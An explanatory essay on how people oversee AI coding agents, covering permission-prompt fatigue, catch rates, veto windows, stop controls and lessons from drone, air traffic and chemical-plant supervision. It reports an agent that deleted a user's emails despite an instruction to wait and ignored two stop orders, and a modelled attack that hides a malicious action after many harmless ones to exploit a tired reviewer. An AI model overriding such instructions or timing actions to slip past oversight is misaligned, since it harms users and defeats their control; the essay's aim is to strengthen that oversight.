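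Bad requests were also more common in Yan's experiment, where they made up 7 of the 18, than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw one planted command in a whole session. Someone who has just refused a bad request has good reason to read the next one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants blocked 45% of the unsafe requests, which is closer to Yan's result than to Anthropic's. They did so even though two-thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. In one scenario, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

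A higher share of bad requests does not always help, though. In Yan's group with the model, 7 of every 10 prompts were overreach, yet people did no better than the group that saw 7 in 18. People may need to see some bad requests to stay suspicious, but beyond a certain point, more of them may make little difference. This is a guess, because none of these experiments deliberately varied the share.

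The wording of the prompts probably matters as well. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, while a dangerous shell command takes some skill to interpret. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of better information, keeping the number of requests and the share of unsafe ones the same:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
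|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last improvement, from 67.5% to 75.8%, may be due to chance, since each version had only 20 participants. The overall rise of about 31 points is less likely to be due to chance. It supports the conclusion from the pilots' experiments that an approver needs to know an action's effects, and it suggests that some apparent inattention is a lack of information.

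It also shows how much time careful approval takes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 33 seconds to judge, a supervisor spends about nine hours reading for every harmful request. Yan's participants had no other work to do, whereas a developer has a program to finish. Ordinary coding is more like Anthropic's experiment, because harmful requests are rare, the commands are technical and the person has another job to do, so 14% is probably a better guide to everyday approval than 60%.

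### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who review code carefully still approve some actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

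Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved without close review was highest, at 36%, for using the internet, external services or connected tools. It was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, so developers do make some allowance for risk, but even there it was 21%.

Reviewing code and approving actions are different jobs. A developer can study a diff and return to it later, but an action may leave no trace in the code. A developer can check every line of a migration script and still approve running it against the wrong database. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

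Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so these groups probably differ in other ways, such as how much work they delegate. Still, the results do not support the idea that warning people about agents is enough to make them read the prompts.

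All of this is self-reported. When an action is familiar and harmless, approving it without close review may be sensible, and Wu and colleagues do not count this as a mistake. They measured habits only once and did not record how many prompts each person faced. One of their hypotheses for future research is that people look less closely as requests pile up.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

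Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during those months, and better code would earn more approvals and need fewer comments. In a model that included both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, approval followed experience more closely, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean a growing backlog.

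Research on security warnings gives better evidence that repetition itself does harm. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that users' adherence to permission warnings fell substantially over three weeks. When the appearance of the warnings kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. If people had ignored the warnings only because they had learned from experience that the risk was small, a new appearance should have made little difference. At least part of the decline must therefore be habituation, a weakening response to something seen many times.

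Agent makers could vary the look of their prompts in the same way, and perhaps reserve a distinctive design for actions that can't be undone. This would only help people pay attention to the prompt. An engineer who looks closely at a request to run `make test` still can't tell from it whether the command deletes customer data.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some attention, a harmless request can make the next harmful one more dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this as a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

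r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is her capacity, the number she can handle before she begins to tire. Beyond C, each request lowers her reliability by a fixed amount (the slope) until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Her chance of catching one then falls to 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 at the 35th request, 0.5 at the 50th, and the floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

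Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and every tenth one is dangerous. If the reviewer has to review all 100, her chances of catching the dangerous ones are, in order, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then 0.2 for each of the last four. These add up to 5.2, so on average she lets 4.8 of the 10 through.

Suppose instead that a filter picks out 30 actions for her to approve and lets the rest run. It misses one of the dangerous actions, and the other nine reach her as every third request up to the 27th. She has barely tired by then, so she catches 8.96 of them on average. About one dangerous action gets through, almost entirely because of the filter's miss. With 70 fewer actions to review, she and the filter together stop almost four more dangerous actions than she did when reviewing all 100 alone.

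The filter can miss some dangerous actions and still help. In this example, sending her 30 requests is safer than sending all 100 as long as those 30 include at least six of the ten dangerous actions. With a worse filter, asking about everything would be safer, despite the fatigue.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions chosen to be difficult, using a language model to score the risk of each. Asking the reviewer about only some actions was safer than asking about all of them. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about all. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39%. A reviewer with more capacity could therefore usefully take more requests.

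An attacker could also exploit the decline by placing a malicious action after many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that requests approval for 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. If the policy requests approval for 26% of them, the attacker needs roughly 100 before the reviewer starts to become less reliable. Process plants have a related problem with floods of alarms.

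These results depend on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. If reviewers' reliability never fell, asking them about more actions could never let more harm through and would only take more of their time. The formula also leaves out rest, although a real reviewer may recover during a break. Turan presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reviewer catches 17% during her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she reviews all 100 actions in the example, she catches about 1.1 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the filter sends her only 30, including nine of the dangerous ones, she catches about 1.5. Asking less often is better, but between eight and nine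 dangerous actions get through either way. Cutting the number of prompts helps a great deal when a fresh reviewer catches most dangerous commands, but achieves little when she approves most of them, unless the remaining prompts also become easier to judge.

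## Watching and stopping: can the supervisor intervene in time?

An engineer who has had enough of permission prompts can let the agent act, watch what it does and stop it if it goes wrong. She no longer has to judge hundreds of harmless requests, but she does have to beat a clock. Five things must happen before the damage is final:

1. She notices that something may be wrong.
2. She diagnoses it, at least well enough to tell a mistake from a correct step that looks odd.
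3. She decides whether to stop the agent.
4. She issues the stop, perhaps with a keystroke or a message.
5. The stop takes effect.

Management by exception prevents the harm only if the times for these steps add up to less than the time to harm:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(issue) + t(effect) < t(harm)

Suppose she gives an agent a two-hour refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Twenty minutes in, the agent starts to rewrite the rule for rounding invoices, which it should have left alone. It is working on a separate copy of the code and will release its changes when the two hours are up, so she has 100 minutes to stop it. She checks its progress every 15 minutes. Compare this with the last line of her migration, which deletes a column in three seconds while she watches the screen:

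| Step | Refactoring | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Up to 15 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Diagnose | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Decide | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| Issue the stop | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Stop takes effect | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Total | Up to 29 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Time to harm | 100 minutes | 3 seconds |

The supervisor can stop the refactoring with more than an hour to spare. If she left for an hour's lunch at the worst moment, the steps would take 74 minutes and she would still be in time, but a 90-minute lunch would make her four minutes late. The deletion finishes before she has read the command. Even working twice as fast, she would need five seconds to stop it, and it takes only three. Once it has finished, she depends on a backup or some other way to undo it.

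The length of a task is a poor guide to how quickly it can cause harm. An agent that spends two hours on a refactoring may run a three-second clean-up script halfway through. The supervisor would have plenty of time to catch a rounding mistake in the refactored code, but no realistic chance of catching a mistake in the script.

A veto window gives the supervisor more time to intervene. If the software announces the deletion five minutes before it starts, she has 303 seconds instead of three, which is ample if she sees the announcement. But if she only looks at the screen every 15 minutes, her chance of seeing it in time is about a third, because she needs eight seconds after noticing, which leaves 295 useful seconds out of the 900 between looks. A sound or a message to her phone would improve the odds, as alarms do in process plants.

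Better displays may help supervisors notice a fault sooner without helping them find its source any faster. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military operators monitored five simulated drones, comparing 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist. They took about three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route, and 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. Porat and colleagues then marked each reading as normal, warning or fault, and put all the drones on one screen. With this display, the operators detected faults in about five seconds but were no quicker at finding the source. Similarly, a coding tool that turns a line red when a test fails can get an engineer to look sooner, but she still has to work out what the agent did.

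### Stop orders that had no effect

The last two steps can fail too, even though they look trivial. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and handles chores such as email. Tom's Hardware reported that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she was pleading with it by instant message. It continued until she ran to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent, and killed the processes. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her post about the incident: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." The OECD's AI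 incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue had asked for management by consent, but her instruction to wait existed only in the conversation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the loss of that instruction to context compaction. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software condenses earlier text to make room. Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, according to Ahmed, and later called moving to her much larger real inbox a "rookie mistake".

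The agent had therefore switched from asking for approval to proceeding unless stopped, though nobody had chosen this, and Yue learned of it from the deletions. Yan, whose paper opens with this incident, concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A rule in the permission settings is more reliable because it does not depend on the conversation.

A stop order in a chat, like any other chat instruction, works only if the software passes it to the model before the next deletion and the model acts on it. Killing the process works whatever the model does, which is probably why running to the computer succeeded after the messages had failed.

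Emptying an inbox takes time, so even a late stop can save some of the messages. If an agent deletes two messages a second and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to stop it, she loses 180 messages. With a stop button that works from her phone in ten seconds, she would lose 20. An engineer who plans to rely on stopping an agent should first test the stop control from wherever she will be while the agent works.

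### Too early to justify, too late to help

With a working stop control, the engineer could save time by stopping the agent whenever something looks odd and finding out why afterwards, but she would interrupt a lot of good work because most odd-looking steps are harmless. If she waits until she is sure, most of the damage may already be done. Dekker and Woods found that air traffic controllers faced the same dilemma.

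In the 1990s, aviation planners were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in one. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline) mock handbook pages of the future rules, then gathered them around a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after announcing a climb.

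The group could not agree on where this aircraft would go. One controller expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, and another thought it would hold near its destination until its scheduled arrival. Its flight plan ended at its home base, but the pilot doubted that most crews would continue that far. Existing procedures for radio failure did not settle the question, because crews don't always follow them.

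The controllers then considered how to intervene. The strongest option, which one of them wanted, was to take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Someone suggested that every pilot announce each manoeuvre before making it, but a colleague replied that he would ignore such messages while dealing with an emergency, much as busy developers ignore permission prompts. Controlling only the aircraft at the front might push them into the path of those behind, and a general warning would help little when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?", and another suggested that the pilots had a better view of the problem anyway.

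Dekker and Woods trace the deadlock to three choices that depend on each other: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control, and how much authority to take from each. Early on, controllers can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many. This slows traffic, adds to the controllers' work, and annoys pilots who see no reason for the restrictions. Later, controllers know which aircraft are affected, but the situation is deteriorating and they have time to give detailed instructions to only a few.

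The engineer faces a milder version of this problem. When the agent opens the file with the rounding rule, it may only be reading it. If she stops it for that, she will also stop it for many harmless actions. If she waits until it has changed sixty files, she can be certain of the mistake, but the code will be half converted and somebody will have to fix it. Unlike an aircraft, which has to keep flying while the controllers decide, an agent can usually pause between tool calls. A pause delays the work by a few minutes and prevents further changes while she decides, provided that nothing the agent has already started keeps running. Pausing helps much less during an outage, which continues while the agent waits.

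Software could monitor the agent and alert the engineer when she is needed, but somebody has to choose the threshold for the alert. Dekker and Woods argue that such thresholds typically trigger either too early, before the alert means much, or too late, when the person has to take over in the middle of the trouble. This is partly because software detects anomalies more easily than exceptions, by which they mean problems that somebody is handling badly. For example, an alert set to trigger at fifty changed files will go off during a harmless renaming across the whole codebase, but not when the agent changes one line of the rounding rule.

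Experience may not correct the supervisor's threshold for intervening either. If she stops the agent early and nothing bad happens, she can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or interrupted good work. Dekker and Woods expect controllers to drift towards intervening late, have a scare, intervene early for a while and then drift back. They recommend that the automation report how difficult it is to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes an emergency. A coding agent could report that it has failed the same test three times and is about to try a different approach.

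These conclusions come from detailed observation of small groups, not from measured reaction times. The participants could not agree even though the radar picture was static and they had no strict time limit. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steelworks, where supervisors often let anomalies escalate because they didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with the automation's attempt to correct them. People who watch an agent fail a test have the same reason to wait, since the agent's next step may well fix the problem.

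### Thirty seconds to veto a drone strike

A veto window removes some of this uncertainty because the supervisor knows what will happen and when. Participants in the MIT drone simulation had such a window. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of how they used it.

Twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving air force officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they read the schedule from a table and armed and fired every weapon themselves. The next level showed the schedule as a coloured timeline, and the third also marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them. At the highest level, management by exception, the software armed and fired unless the participant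 vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The veto box showed the target, the planned action and a countdown. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the mission and one with 13.

Management by exception did well on most measures. It had the best performance score, although in the busier session it clearly beat only the third level. Drones spent less time waiting for attention than at any other level, and the difference was clearest when compared with the manual level. Participants understood the current situation better, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screens, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

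Participants still let the software destroy targets after headquarters had cancelled the strikes. Headquarters cancelled some strikes in each session, using a red message in a chat window and a sound to alert participants. Across all four levels, drones hit a cancelled target once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones. Participants had roughly 24 and 36 opportunities for this error, so the rate rose from about 4% to about 19%. The manual and exception groups made more of these errors than the two groups in between, but the difference between levels was not statistically significant (p = 0.878). With eight errors among 12 people, only a very large difference would have reached significance, so the experiment cannot show whether management by exception makes such errors more or less likely.

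Cummings and Mitchell suspect that people in the exception group showed automation bias, meaning they did not look for evidence against what the computer was about to do. That may be right, but people at the manual level, who fired every weapon themselves, also hit cancelled targets. A simpler explanation for both groups is that the news that a target was cancelled appeared in the chat window, and participants had to remember it when the time came to fire or veto.

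Thirty seconds was plenty of time for the participants to click on a box, but they had no reason to click. A longer countdown would not have given them one, though a warning in the box that headquarters had cancelled the strike might have. The engineer has the same problem if her veto window shows only that the migration will run in five minutes. If it also shows the number of addresses in each table, she can see why she should cancel.

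Participants lost points for wrong targets but could earn them back elsewhere, so a good overall score could hide a rare mistake that would be irreversible in reality, such as bombing the wrong people. For this reason, Cummings and Mitchell doubt that management by exception is suitable for releasing weapons, despite its better overall performance, and think it fits reconnaissance better. Watching also took attention. The speed with which participants answered their commanders' questions showed how much attention they had to spare, and overall the exception group was no faster than the manual group. Mitchell and colleagues think it took effort to keep up with a mission that participants weren't carrying out themselves.

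The experiment did not include true management by consent. Ruff and colleagues had directly compared management by consent with management by exception, for one person supervising up to four simulated vehicles. According to Porat and colleagues, the 2002 study by Ruff's team found that consent had clear advantages over both exception and manual control. But Cummings and Mitchell report that a 2004 follow-up found no difference.

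Participants performed worst at the third level of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which Cummings and Mitchell consider the closest to consent. This is weak evidence against the first Ruff study. At this level, the software suggested schedule changes, but participants still fired by hand. Performance was poor mainly because some participants saw the warnings about busy periods and kept asking headquarters for later deadlines, neglecting more urgent work. Small differences in the display may have mattered as much as the regime, and none of these experiments gives a general reason to prefer either consent or exception.

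### Supervising several agents

Many developers run several agents at once, and a supervisor who is busy with one is slower to notice trouble in another. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then takes to put it right:

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

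If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of the engineer's time, she can spend those 20 minutes on five other agents, which makes six in all. This assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two delays. In a queueing delay, an agent waits because she is busy with another one. In an unawareness delay, it waits because she hasn't realised that it needs her:

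capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing delay + unawareness delay) + 1

If each agent waits an average of one minute in the queue and five minutes unnoticed, her capacity falls to three agents (20 ÷ 10 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in the MIT drone experiment. On average, interaction accounted for 81.5 seconds of waiting, queueing for 35.0 seconds and unawareness for 263.7 seconds. Unawareness made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the delays lowered the estimated capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was smallest under management by exception, which spared participants from firing each weapon but still left them unaware of some problems. Longer delays from unawareness were associated with lower performance scores, with a correlation of −0.89.

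These figures come from 12 people and four drones, and even the corrected figure is only an upper limit. The formula assumes that the machines are alike and independent of each other, but coding agents that edit the same codebase are not independent, because a mistake by one can cause problems for all of them.

The number a supervisor can handle also depends on the task. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could control the missions of only three. Likewise, an engineer may be able to check that a dozen agents are still running but properly correct far fewer.

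The timing condition must also count the time a problem goes unnoticed or waits while the supervisor is busy. Suppose the engineer spends ten minutes diagnosing one agent's mistake while a second agent starts something that will cause lasting damage in eight. She could have managed either agent alone, but she will reach the second two minutes too late. She could avoid this by pausing the other agents while she deals with the first. Cummings and Mitchell describe one overloaded participant who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six, and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Two participants are weak evidence, but their results favour supervising a few agents properly over glancing at all of them.

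### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that as Claude Code users gain experience, they use full automatic approval more often, from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, and also interrupt the agent more often, from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

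Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. It argues that effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the rise in interruptions less weight, observing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without one.

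Some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can say no when the prompt appears, but a user who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting, so users may not be correcting the agent more often overall. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the users who interrupt more may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

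People seem to have interrupted mostly to steer the agent. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Preventing harm is not among these common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage.

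A higher rate of interruption is not always a good sign, either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably gave them less to correct, so the drop does not suggest that they became worse supervisors. A catch rate would be better evidence. To measure it, a researcher could plant harmful actions in sessions with automatic approval and count how many the users stopped before the damage was done.

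In ordinary use, the supervisor can usually intervene in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who waits for the agent can inspect its work within a minute, before most coding mistakes do any harm. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' own agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, though, an agent that makes sixty calls per session would take about one irreversible action every two sessions, and its user would have only seconds to stop it.

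People also seem to be less involved in more complex work. By Anthropic's estimate, a person had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since the model that produced them sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help when the agent detects a possible mistake, but they would not have helped Yue, whose agent had lost the instruction that should have made it stop and ask.

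The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. In August, when Anthropic made automated review the default, it advertised that users could leave agents running for hours on large tasks. A user who does so may not notice a mistake for hours. That could still be soon enough if a refactoring waits for her review, but not if it is released automatically when finished.

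## Alarms, automatic trips and permits in process plants and aircraft

Chemical plants also run for hours with nobody touching the controls, and some of their hazards develop faster than a person can react. Their engineers combine several oversight regimes in one plant. Routine control runs automatically, alarms alert an operator when something goes wrong, automatic trips shut equipment down without human approval, and hazardous work cannot start without a written permit.

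A chemical plant might have a reactor, a vessel in which chemicals react and give off heat. A controller reads the temperature every second and adjusts a cooling valve to hold it at 80°C. At 90°C an alarm sounds, and the operator may start a spare pump. At 110°C a separate system closes the feed valve and fully opens the cooling valve. Before a fitter can weld a bracket to the vessel, the person in charge of the area must sign a permit confirming that someone has emptied the vessel and isolated it from the rest of the plant.

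| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Routine control | The controller keeps adjusting the valve | Exception |
| Alarm | The temperature may go on rising | Exception, with a call for help |
| Trip | The reactor shuts down | Exception |
| Permit to work | The welding does not start | Consent |
| Request to bypass a trip | The trip stays in service | Consent |

The controller acts without human approval because it moves its valve thousands of times a day and almost every move is trivial. The trip may act only once in several years, and its effect is drastic, but it also acts without approval because there may be no time to get it.

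### What counts as an alarm

Most plants base their alarm practice on a few documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, first appeared in 1999, and EEMUA (2024) is its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which combines definitions from EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that needs action from the operator. By this definition, a message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, because nothing is wrong, and neither is a signal of a fault that the operator can do nothing about.

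Plants apply this test through a review called rationalisation. For each proposed alarm, a team writes down the likely cause, what the operator should do, what will happen if the operator doesn't act, and how long the operator has to respond. If the team can't name a response, the signal should be logged instead of raising an alarm.

Most permission prompts would not meet this criterion because, although they require an answer, usually nothing is wrong and the answer is yes. A message that the agent is about to run the tests belongs in a log, but three failures of the same test might justify an alarm if the engineer can do something useful about them.

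The documents also limit how many alarms one operator should receive. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical figures:

| Alarms per operator | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants base such figures on published standards and often copy them directly. ABB, which makes control systems, quotes a stricter benchmark from EEMUA 191 of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It also recommends giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms and medium priority to 15%, so that urgent alarms stand out.

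IChemE defines an alarm flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These thresholds are a rule of thumb for what a person can manage, and there is no reason to think performance collapses at exactly the eleventh alarm.

A low daily average can hide a flood of alarms. If an operator receives 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of two days, the average is 137.5 a day, which meets even the stricter benchmark. The flood may touch only two of the 288 ten-minute periods, or 0.7%, so the plant also passes the test on the share of periods in flood. It fails only the limit on the worst ten minutes. Someone who sets a daily limit on an agent's alerts would need a similar limit on bursts.

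### The Milford Haven explosion

An alarm flood preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate that defines a flood.

The operators also had wrong and incomplete information about the plant. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. In those conditions, an operator can respond correctly to each alarm and still not find the blockage.

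The excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective when they most needed to work out what was happening, though fewer alarms would not have fixed the valve or the screens. HSE also blames inadequate maintenance and a modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences. Floods of alarms tend to come at critical moments because one fault disturbs many measurements, each with its own alarm. Software fails in much the same way. When a shared database stops, every service that uses it may raise an alert, and an agent's request for help becomes one message among hundreds.

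HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator who hopes to recover a process has good reasons to delay a shutdown, since it interrupts production and the next adjustment might work. More time or better alarms may not change the operator's decision, which is one argument for an automatic trip.

### Alerts that are often wrong

An operator who can handle the number of alarms still has to decide whether to believe them. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish two kinds of dependence on an alert in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). False alerts reduce compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, and missed hazards reduce reliance, which is feeling safe to do something else while it is silent.

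Earlier research, including a review by Wickens and Dixon, suggests that when an alert is right less than about 75% of the time, people may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it. A supervisor can therefore do worse with a poor alert than with none.

Alerts with the same overall accuracy can make different mixtures of errors. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were real conflicts, and the alert missed 10 of these and gave 10 false warnings. In the second experiment, a more sensitive alert missed only 4 conflicts but gave 16 false warnings. The pilots complied with it less, but they did better at both the joystick task and telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens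 and Colcombe conclude that misses are serious enough to justify some extra false alerts.

This conclusion may not hold where real hazards are rare. More than half the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so even the more sensitive alert was correct 42 of the 58 times it sounded. Suppose an alert with the same error rates monitors an agent that takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. It would catch about 9 of the harmful actions but also sound for about 466 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 2% of its warnings would be correct, and an engineer would soon stop reading them. Wickens and Colcombe recognize this general problem, noting that well over half of conflict alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems.

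They found no overall benefit from adding a milder "maybe" warning for doubtful cases. In the first experiment, the warning sped up pilots' responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them down when the task was hard.

### Why a trip does not wait for the operator

Automatic trips are part of a plant's safety instrumented system, the term used in IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. A sensor takes a reading, a second device compares it with a limit, and a third, such as a valve, acts if the limit is crossed. Engineers normally keep this system separate from the ordinary controls because a trip may be needed when those controls have failed.

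Whether to rely on an alarm or a trip depends first on how soon harm would occur. If the operator cannot diagnose the problem and act in that time, engineers do not count the alarm as protection in the safety calculation. Even with enough time, they usually assume that the operator will fail to prevent the accident one time in ten. *Alarm system management procedures*, a post on the engineering forum Instrumentation Tools, quotes guidance that a plant claiming a lower failure rate must treat the alarm and its operator together as a safety-related system, which needs a safety integrity level, a formal grade of reliability. A level 1 protection fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and a level 2 protection fails between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

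Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once every ten years. The operator has 20 minutes to respond and fails one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The expected rate of accidents is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If the reactor overheats in 90 seconds instead, the operator can't be counted on to respond in time, and the rate rises to one in 1,000 years. To bring the rate back down to one in 10,000 years, the trip would have to fail only one time in 1,000.

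Multiplying the rates assumes that the two protections fail independently. If the alarm and the trip share a thermometer and it sticks at 80°C, both fail. A human reviewer can likewise share an automated reviewer's weaknesses, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

The one-in-ten failure rate assumed for plant operators is also optimistic for permission prompts. It applies to someone who has a clear alarm, a planned response and time to carry it out. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. A safety engineer who credited an approval step with that performance would lower the accident rate by only 14%.

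### Permits, and permission to bypass a trip

A permit to work names the job, the place, the hours and the precautions, and the person who signs it is responsible for checking that the precautions are in place. It is a narrow form of management by consent. For example, a fitter might have permission to weld one bracket on one emptied vessel this afternoon, but would need a new permit to do it tomorrow.

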